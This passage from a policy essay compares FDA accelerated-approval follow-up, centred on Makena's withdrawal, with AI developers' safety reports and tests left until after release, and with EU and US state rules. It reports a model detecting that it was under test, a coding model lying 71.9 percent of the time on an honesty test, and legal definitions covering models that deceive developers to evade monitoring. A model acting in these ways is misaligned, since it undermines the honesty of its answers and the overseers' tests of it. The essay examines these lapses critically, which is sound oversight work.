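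Covis conceded that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies. It argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States, and had therefore missed a benefit for women at higher risk. This was possible, but the FDA's staff looked for such a benefit in several groups of women and found none. They also applied one of Covis's analyses to the first trial and did not see the pattern Covis had reported.

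Early approval may have led to the foreign enrolment. American women could already get Makena on prescription, which probably made them less willing to join a trial that might give them a placebo. If so, selling the drug made it harder to test. The company later used the trial's weaknesses to defend the drug.

Covis proposed a third trial lasting four to six years, during which Makena would stay on the market for higher-risk women. In slides for the hearing, Covis said that 80 percent of the doctors it had surveyed would probably recommend a placebo trial to patients if Makena kept its approval, but only 15 percent if the FDA withdrew it. The panel's patient representative expected the opposite. She said that if Makena were on the market when she was offered a place in a trial, "I would find a way to get it".

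The 2022 panel voted 14–1 against leaving Makena on sale during another trial. Several members thought the drug might still work for some patients, and one, the biostatistician Ellenberg, said "We just don't know." They voted against keeping it on sale because they thought the company had to show that the drug worked.

Covis offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily if patients partway through treatment could finish their 21-week courses and the company could use up its stock. The FDA's drug centre refused, according to Healio (2023). The final decision took effect the day it was issued and also covered eight generic versions (FDA, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that this was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market. In every earlier case, the company had withdrawn its drug once the FDA made clear that it intended to order removal.

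### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the scheme in December 2022. It was responding to delays so long that some companies had not enrolled a single patient more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. The law exempted withdrawals already in progress, so it did nothing to speed up Makena's. For other drugs, it works like this:

1. Before approval, the FDA can require the confirmatory trial to be under way, or it can set a date after approval by which the trial must start. Draft guidance from January 2025 generally counts a trial as under way if it has a target completion date, has made progress and has begun enrolling patients, Targeted Oncology reports.
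2. By the day of approval, the FDA sets the conditions for the trial. According to FDA Law Blog (2025), these may include enrolment targets, milestones and a completion date.
3. After approval, the company must report its progress every six months.
4. If the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA can use a quicker withdrawal procedure. The company gets an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The company can ask for an advisory panel only if no panel has already considered the matter.

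The last step removes the kind of hearing that took up two years of the Makena case. A panel had already advised on Makena in 2019, so the company might not have been able to demand another panel.

The FDA has also said that it will not grant accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial is not feasible, RAPS reports. This is a sensible condition for any deferral of evidence, because deferring a test that cannot be run waives it permanently.

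The reform still relies on the FDA to use its powers. Feldman, an expert interviewed in an NPR report carried by KMUW (2023), called those powers generally "discretionary rather than mandatory". An approval does not lapse automatically when a company misses a milestone.

### What has changed since

The withdrawal of Zepzelca, the fastest recent one, is encouraging but provides little evidence about the reform. The drug, which treats small cell lung cancer, received accelerated approval in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. On 12 June 2026 its maker, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, announced that the confirmatory trial had failed. Patients who took Zepzelca alone lived for a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

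That took less than four months, compared with 49 for Makena. But Jazz asked for the withdrawal itself, as companies sometimes did before the reform, and it could keep selling Zepzelca for another use that the FDA had approved in 2025, whereas Covis stood to lose Makena altogether. Jazz's case therefore doesn't show how well the new procedure works when a company in Covis's position fights the withdrawal.

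It is also early to judge whether the reform has sped up trials. A cancer drug given accelerated approval in early 2023 would have reached the old median of 3.1 years only in spring 2026. Many of the overdue trials that Du and colleagues counted are probably for drugs approved before the reform, when the FDA had less power to set conditions.

Other kinds of follow-up study are still running late. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 over objections from some of its own experts. One objection was that there was too little safety data, so the FDA required a further study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the company had enrolled 21. Liver damage was one of the side effects the study was supposed to examine, and the FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases possibly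 or probably linked to the drug. The case shows what can happen to patients while a safety question stays open, but it is not evidence against the reform, because Tavneos did not go through accelerated approval.

### Leverage before and after approval

Before approval, a company that wants to sell its drug has a strong reason to do what the FDA asks. Afterwards it already has the sales, and it could lose the product by finishing the trial. The FDA can still threaten withdrawal, but that is a drastic response to a late trial, especially if the drug may be helping people who have few alternatives. Patients, doctors and investors have more to lose once a drug is on sale, and some of them will defend it.

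Tibau and colleagues found that drugs gained regular approval in a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. The gap remained when the researchers included drugs that the FDA had withdrawn, so it does not just reflect the drugs that succeeded.

Some of this difference arises because a trial that starts earlier will usually finish sooner. Companies with better drugs may also be more eager to start early, in which case forcing a reluctant company to do so would save less time than the difference implies. But an early start is valuable whatever the reason for it, because the company has to design the trial and find its first patients before it has any sales to protect.

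Before the reform, the FDA already recommended starting confirmatory trials early. Pink Sheet, a publication on drug regulation, explained that the agency had limited leverage because its guidance did not have the force of law. Richard Pazdur, who then led the FDA's cancer centre, was particularly worried about companies with little money that wanted to get a "foot in the door" with a small early study. Such a company might intend to run a confirmatory trial but be unable to pay for it, and no penalty after approval would change that.

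The FDA keeps some leverage after approval. Companies gave up dozens of approvals without a formal order, and a company with other drugs awaiting review has good reason to stay on reasonable terms with the agency. But the FDA lacks a moderate penalty that it could use routinely, such as a limit on new prescriptions while a trial is overdue, so it will tend to send reminders rather than ban a drug.

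Requiring an early start also means that some patients will wait longer for a drug that works. The delay matters most for rare diseases, where recruiting even the first few patients can be slow. The FDA can decide case by case whether to require an early start. If it lets a company start late, it should settle the start date, the enrolment targets and the consequences of missing them before approval, while the company still needs the FDA's agreement.

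## Safety tests and reports AI developers left until after release

AI developers have mostly set their own timetables for safety work left until after release, or set none. Outsiders therefore have to compare release dates with later documents to work out what a developer left unfinished. By contrast, a drug company that sells a medicine before finishing its confirmatory trial has agreed a timetable with the FDA.

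A late report is usually less serious than a late test, because the developer's own staff already know the results, whereas nobody knows the results of a test that has not been run. When a model is released without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has run the tests.

The table lists safety documents that were missing when a model came out or a deadline passed.

| Model or document | Released or due | What was missing | What appeared later | In use by then? |
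|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | System card | System card on 25 February, 23 days later | Yes |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Model card | Short card on 16 April, 22 days later, and a longer report in late June | Yes |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | System card | No card, but some safety scores about a month later | Yes |
| xAI's safety framework | 10 May 2025 | Final version | Framework dated 20 August, 102 days late | Does not apply |
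| Update to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | Published safety tests of the update | Card for what seems to be the same underlying model on 19 February, 7 days later | Yes |
| Contemplating mode of Meta's Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Separate safety report | Report on 3 June, 56 days later | Yes |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | Model card | xAI has since published a card | Unclear |

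### Late reports in 2025

OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds, without a system card. *We're in Deep Research*, a blog post written soon afterwards, said this went against the spirit of promises that AI companies had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) stated that the company had done its safety testing before releasing the tool to Pro subscribers. Pro cost $200 a month, and subscribers to the $20 Plus plan got access on the day the card came out (Willison, 2025). If OpenAI's account is right, only the report was late, and it was published in time for what was probably a much larger group of users.

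Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card, a key safety report. Two weeks later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent violation of Google's promises to the US government and at international summits. Google called the card "forthcoming" and published it a week later. It was six pages long, and Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". Google told the magazine that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was inaccurate.

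Google made two further promises in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It would publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and it would regularly publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". The technical report came out in late June, so Google seems to have kept the first promise. But it had tied the date to a milestone it controlled, and the public was already using the preview. In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay, according to Fortune (2025). The company replied that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model.

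Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Gemini 3 Pro with the date 18 November 2025, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks, came out the same month. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, credited Google with publishing safety results along with the model. The criticism may have contributed to the change, but Google may already have planned it.

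OpenAI deferred the system card for deep research but waived the one for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model, so there won't be ...", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). When OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT in May, it also launched a web page for safety results, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 at resisting human-written jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards). On StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, it scored only 0.23, behind OpenAI's o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini, VentureBeat reported. Software developers had by then been building on GPT-4.1 for a month, and some would presumably have wanted these results earlier.

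xAI's missing document was the rulebook itself. The company published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline of 10 May for the final version, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported. The framework that eventually appeared, xAI (2025), is dated 20 August. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls it six months late, because the companies at the Seoul summit had promised their frameworks for February. In the meantime xAI had released a major model, Grok 4, without a system card (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The missed date therefore meant that xAI launched Grok 4 before it had finished the policy that was supposed to govern such launches.

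### Stronger modes of a model already tested

GPT-5.4 Pro had no published tests of its own, which was not unusual in 2026. Google and Meta also released modes that give a model more reasoning time or run several copies of it at once, and both companies relied partly on tests of the ordinary version.

On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, the extended reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google's notes, the organisation behind the benchmark verified the result. Google's safety framework requires a new risk evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and a score more than double that of Gemini 3 Pro could well qualify.

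Gallagher works with the Midas Project, a watchdog group that asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When pressed, Google said it had run additional tests, which "confirm that the model was safe to launch". A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google cited tests of the wrong model for seven days. The inference is plausible but unproven. The additional tests may well have been adequate, but nobody outside Google could check because it had not published them.

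Meta introduced Contemplating mode, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel, when it launched Muse Spark in April. According to *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, an encyclopedia-style page, Meta rolled the mode out gradually and published a separate safety report on 3 June. The 56 days in the table therefore overstate the wait for anyone who got access late. Meta repeated only a "targeted subset" of the tests from the main Muse Spark report, choosing those it considered most relevant to the new mode.

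When a developer releases a mode that lets a model think for longer, repeating only some of the safety tests seems a good compromise. The developer rarely needs to repeat a test of, say, offensive language, but it does need to repeat tests of harmful tasks that the model failed before and might now complete, such as planning a cyberattack. OpenAI did roughly this when it tested GPT-5 Pro separately on biology. By the day people can use the mode, the developer should explain which tests it repeated and why.

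### Requirements that the developer interprets

Some safety issues stay open because a developer decides its own rule does not apply. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classed as having high capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's safety framework as requiring, at that rating, safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged deep in the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods.

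OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure that kind of autonomy. This undermines its defence, because without such a measure it could not show that the model lacked the capability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, it would have been more cautious to apply the safeguards until a test of autonomy existed. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before release.

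xAI's dispute was over a number. Its August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported this as a violation on the basis of company documents. xAI said that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. But coding models often work for long stretches without a person watching each step, which makes honesty more important. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. That could be a real improvement, but like hospital departures at three hours and 59 minutes, a result so close to the line deserves a second look.

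By July 2026 xAI had again released a model before its card. Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that Grok 4.5 launched publicly without one (xAI took the name SpaceXAI after SpaceX acquired it). xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed cards, including safety evaluations, for each frontier model. A card for Grok 4.5 now exists, but its emphasis has changed. In April, xAI introduced the Grok 4.20 card as an assessment of "the safety profile" of the model, while the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes its primary purpose as describing capabilities, "to inform where this model is most useful", so checking only whether a card exists would miss the change.

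### Tests that gave no clear answer

In June 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. If a model fails tasks of a certain difficulty, testers can be fairly confident that it cannot do anything much harder. But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR (2026) could not establish a limit. It said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

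METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR also relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. This is a reasonable basis for a judgement, but weaker evidence than a test the model has clearly failed.

METR (2026) followed up 12 weeks later by evaluating the next version, Mythos 5.1. It used a few different tests, including an open-ended research task and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR had more evidence this time, but it based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic, the model's developer, told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. The new tests also provided little evidence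 of how capable Mythos 5 had been when it was released.

Anthropic's own tests had a similar problem. Its August 2026 risk report covered models up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, notes that the company's best tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence. A deadline to rerun a saturated test would not help, because someone has to build a harder one first.

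Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often detected that it was being tested. This casts doubt on good test results, because a model may behave better when it detects a test than it otherwise would.

Meta responded with a new analysis, described in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. It looked for signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour and found some in three of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch, and most of the problem was in outside tests whose materials were already public. This response is better than most in this record because an outsider's finding led to a further check with a published result. But Meta was judging its own model, and such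 effects are hard to detect, so the other 17 evaluations are not necessarily sound. If public test materials were the cause, the obvious next step is to write new ones and keep them private.

### How fast AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The best-documented exchange between a developer and an outside reviewer concerns how much AI is accelerating AI research. Fast acceleration could leave less time to notice and fix safety problems. Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for it, which is reached when AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

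In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and concluded that Anthropic had not supported it adequately. METR criticized the use of a staff survey, because its own research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took into account changes that Anthropic planned to make and reached the same verdict. METR promised a further review if the published changes differed materially from those plans. This is a useful safeguard, because a reviewer who accepts a planned correction would otherwise close the issue before the correction is made.

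In its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not believe the pace had yet doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read a private version of the report and found that Anthropic was less certain in that version. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

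The public statement was therefore defensible but not very informative. A reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not guess that the company considered two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

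METR's own estimate shows how hard the threshold is to apply. METR tracked a composite score of many benchmarks and found that Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team concluded, partly from evidence they could not publish, that the true figure was about two. In an informal poll, staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which supports METR's earlier doubts about surveys.

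Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold could also depend on whether the definition includes other causes of the speed-up, such as hiring. METR thought, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026. If the overall pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.8 times the old rate.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that the company had met it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the card concerned one model and the filing rested on what Anthropic expected from future ones.

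An earlier version of the filing had already warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, so METR's review may not explain the company's decision. Anthropic also did not concede METR's point about July, since it said that its decision was not based on what it had observed in current models. If METR's suspicion is correct, Anthropic recognised the crossing almost four months late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

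The consequences of reaching a threshold probably affect how willing a company is to admit it has done so. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing certain thresholds could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The company dropped its central commitment to pause in February 2026. That may have made it easier to declare in November that it had met a threshold, though the declaration also mattered less without that commitment.

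### Filters that nobody knew were off

The August risk report also disclosed an issue that, unlike the earlier ones, nobody had noticed for 11 months. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with this protection in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After finding the gap, Anthropic retroactively revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

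Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than readers might infer from the number. But nobody knew about the gap, so no executive had accepted the risk or set a date for fixing it, and an exception register would not have listed it. A routine check that each safeguard is running everywhere it should be could have caught the gap, provided that any failure was recorded as a separate issue. FedRAMP asks cloud providers for something similar when a scanner breaks.

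### The reasons developers give

Developers sometimes justify a missing report by calling the release a preview. This is a fair argument when the preview is small, as with a tool that costs $200 a month. It is much weaker for a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released to the public, because the label doesn't reduce the number of people exposed. A preview can also last indefinitely unless the developer sets an end date or a maximum number of users.

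A more common argument is that the release adds no new capability. If a stronger model has already passed a test of dangerous skills, a weaker one will usually pass it too, and repeating the test may take staff time away from more useful work. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is reasonable on those terms. But the argument does not cover safeguards, because a less capable model can be easier to jailbreak, as the StrongReject score suggests GPT-4.1 was. Google's version of the argument is also hard to reconcile with Deep Think's jump on ARC-AGI-2.

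OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually lets a company learn from real use. People find uses and failures that no test team would think of. That is a reason to release a model early, but a developer that has already finished its tests learns nothing extra by holding back the report. A company also learns from real use only about the problems it looks for. Contractors held 133 million conversations with Anthropic's models before the company noticed that the filters were off.

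Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, gave another reason for withholding evidence. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. This is a serious argument for withholding technical methods, because publishing ways to speed up research could worsen the risk METR was studying. It applies much less to a statement that an estimate is close to two.

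### What outsiders cannot see

Outside reviewers can get more access without the public learning much more. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but changed only minor wording and points of method. For its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal training data and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. The evaluators disclosed that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

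Readers also cannot always tell which version of a model a published result describes. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of its Llama 4 model to raise benchmark scores. xAI states in its card for Grok 4.6 that the results come from the final deployed version unless otherwise noted. A developer needs only one sentence to disclose this, but outsiders still have to trust that it is true.

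A full list of open safety issues would be more useful than any of these documents. Meta has promised that its safety reports will describe "any limitations we're still working to address", as well as where its evaluations fell short and how it closed the gaps. But Meta did not mention giving each limitation an owner or a date, and without these, a reader of the next report cannot tell whether an item is late. For now, the closest thing to a shared list is the Midas Project's online tracker, which records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

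Such a tracker can include only lapses that are visible from outside. A watchdog can notice that a promised card is missing, but not that a company dropped a test before announcing it. The record is also biased against companies that disclose more. Anthropic appears in it often, largely because it publishes long risk reports and lets METR criticise them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found some of the August disclosures alarming but still thought slightly better of the company for making them, assuming it had not left out the worst. Counting known lapses would therefore be a poor way to rank developers, and publishing such a ranking would give them a reason to disclose less.

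## Deadlines and exception rules in AI law and company safety frameworks

In most cases where a safety report was missing in 2025, the company had at worst broken a voluntary promise. AI developers now also face deadlines from the EU and three US states. Most of these are for reporting something to a regulator, and very few are for finishing a test or fixing a problem.

### The EU's model report

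The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which has a chapter on safety and security. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the chapter's signatories. Meta declined to sign the code, so it must show compliance another way.

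A signatory must write a model report describing its tests, the risks it found and its safeguards. According to the chapter on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. It goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the public gets at most a summary. The company can redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it.

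The company may send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report "without delay". The interim report must explain why the company thinks the risks are acceptable and whether the model materially changes the wider risk landscape. The company can leave the test results for the full report, so for about three weeks the AI Office may have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence.

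This deferral is still fairly strict because it postpones only the report. The company must complete its risk assessment before release. Google took 16 business days to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it would have just missed the limit.

The Code sets no automatic consequence for a report that is still missing on day 16, so the Commission would have to use its general powers. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists these as requesting information, accessing models and recalling them, starting on 2 August 2026. Recalling a model over a late document would be drastic, like withdrawing a drug over a late trial.

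### Updates, incidents and departures under the Code

A signatory to the Code must send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as no less safe than a reference model that has already passed an assessment.

People can find new ways around an unchanged model's safeguards, so exempting such a model would be a mistake if this were the only rule. But each report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for accepting the risks would no longer hold, and the company must update the report if one of them occurs. Other grounds for an update include a serious incident with a similar model and a big improvement in testing methods. An acceptance of risk can therefore lapse because the facts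 have changed, much as a new entry in CISA's catalogue can shorten the deadline for fixing a software flaw. The weakness is that the company judges whether a condition has occurred, and then has only to update the report "within a reasonable amount of time". The rule is firmer when the company changes the model itself, since it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

Serious incidents have stricter deadlines, which start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send a further report at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has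 adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks.

This is the closest thing in AI regulation to an exception that comes up for repeated review. It sets no deadline for resolving the incident, so a company could send much the same update 13 times a year, but the AI Office would at least know that the issue was still open. Companies don't have to send these updates about an ambiguous test result, however worrying it is.

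The closest thing in the Code to an exception register is a yearly self-assessment, in which each signatory records every instance where it did not follow its own safety framework, and why. If there is a risk of this happening again, the company must plan how to prevent it. However, the Code does not require an owner or a date for each item. It explicitly lets companies keep records of their key safety decisions in different places and compile them only when the AI Office asks. Companies must send the AI Office their framework and any changes to it without being asked, but the Code has no such rule for the self-assessment.

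The Code's exception for information security is more conventional. The Code lists specific protections against model theft, and a company that departs from one must put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in its model report. A regulator can read about this compensating measure in the report, but the exception has no end date and the company doesn't need advance approval.

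The EU has also moved its own deadlines. The National Law Review reported that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties were due to apply. These duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models, but companies that see one deadline move at the last minute may be slower to prepare for the next, just as Texas legislators could count on a special session to save the medical board.

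### Incident reports in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of frontier models. Their strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
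| Time if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines the starting point more precisely. Its 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by leaving its investigation formally open. Illinois may well use a similar starting point, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)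 describes the state's law as closely tracking the other two.

These deadlines will rarely apply to the issues that developers leave open at release. In California and New York, most critical safety incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But a company that finds such deception in a test designed to provoke it has no incident to report. This exclusion makes sense, because a company that had to report every alarming test result as an incident might run fewer tests.

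State deadlines may also be short-lived. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the law as in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal standard. California and New York both let developers report under a federal rule instead if the state accepts that rule as equivalent or stricter.

### What the states require for unresolved findings

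Neither California nor New York requires a developer to keep a list of unresolved safety findings or to close them. In both states, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new frontier model. The summary should include an ambiguous result if it matters to the assessment, but the developer has no specific duty to revisit that result afterward.

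Some other provisions do make companies look at a risk more than once. In California and New York, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but New York's RAISE Act requires the regulator to agree to it. The New York rule is better because developers, like airlines deferring repairs, should not be able to extend their own deadlines indefinitely.

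SB 53 also sets a timetable for handling staff concerns. Employees who work on critical safety risks can report anonymously within the company if they believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger, or that it has broken the law. The company must then update the employee each month on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company doesn't have to fix the problem, but its directors would find it harder to claim later that they hadn't been told about it.

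New York's one real expiry date applies to company information rather than safety issues. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The law requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact details, so a lapse would show only that this information was out of date. If the statement lapses, the regulator can fine the company $1,000 a day. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a full year of fines would be less than 0.1 percent of revenue.

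New York's regulator can require other information in the statement, and it can write new reporting rules if they would help safety and transparency. It might use either power to ask for a list of open safety issues, though a developer could dispute whether the law allows this.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first of the three to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a significant new obligation. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delayed start gives companies time to build compliance programmes. Developers must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of risks from internal use, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI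 Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

A yearly audit could achieve much of what an expiry date does if the auditor lists what is wrong and checks that list a year later, as the auditors at the Department of Veterans Affairs did. An audit that only confirms that a company has the required documents would achieve much less.

In California and New York, a large developer breaks the law if it does not comply with its own safety framework. Kodama and Chen conclude that in California the commitments in a framework are legally binding. An auditor or attorney general can enforce a clear promise, but has little to enforce if the framework lets the company decide case by case.

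### Who can depart from a company's framework

The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. For the versions they assessed, the table shows who makes the final decision and some of the wording that could allow exceptions. Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026.

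| Company | Who decides | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | If competitors lack equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, whose role includes "accepting residual risks" | Leadership can decide without its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | An "appropriate governance function" | A release can be justified by how little risk it adds compared with competitors |
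| Meta | A leadership team | The threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario |
| xAI (August 2025) | Unclear | The company "may" take several steps that it had earlier said it "would" take |

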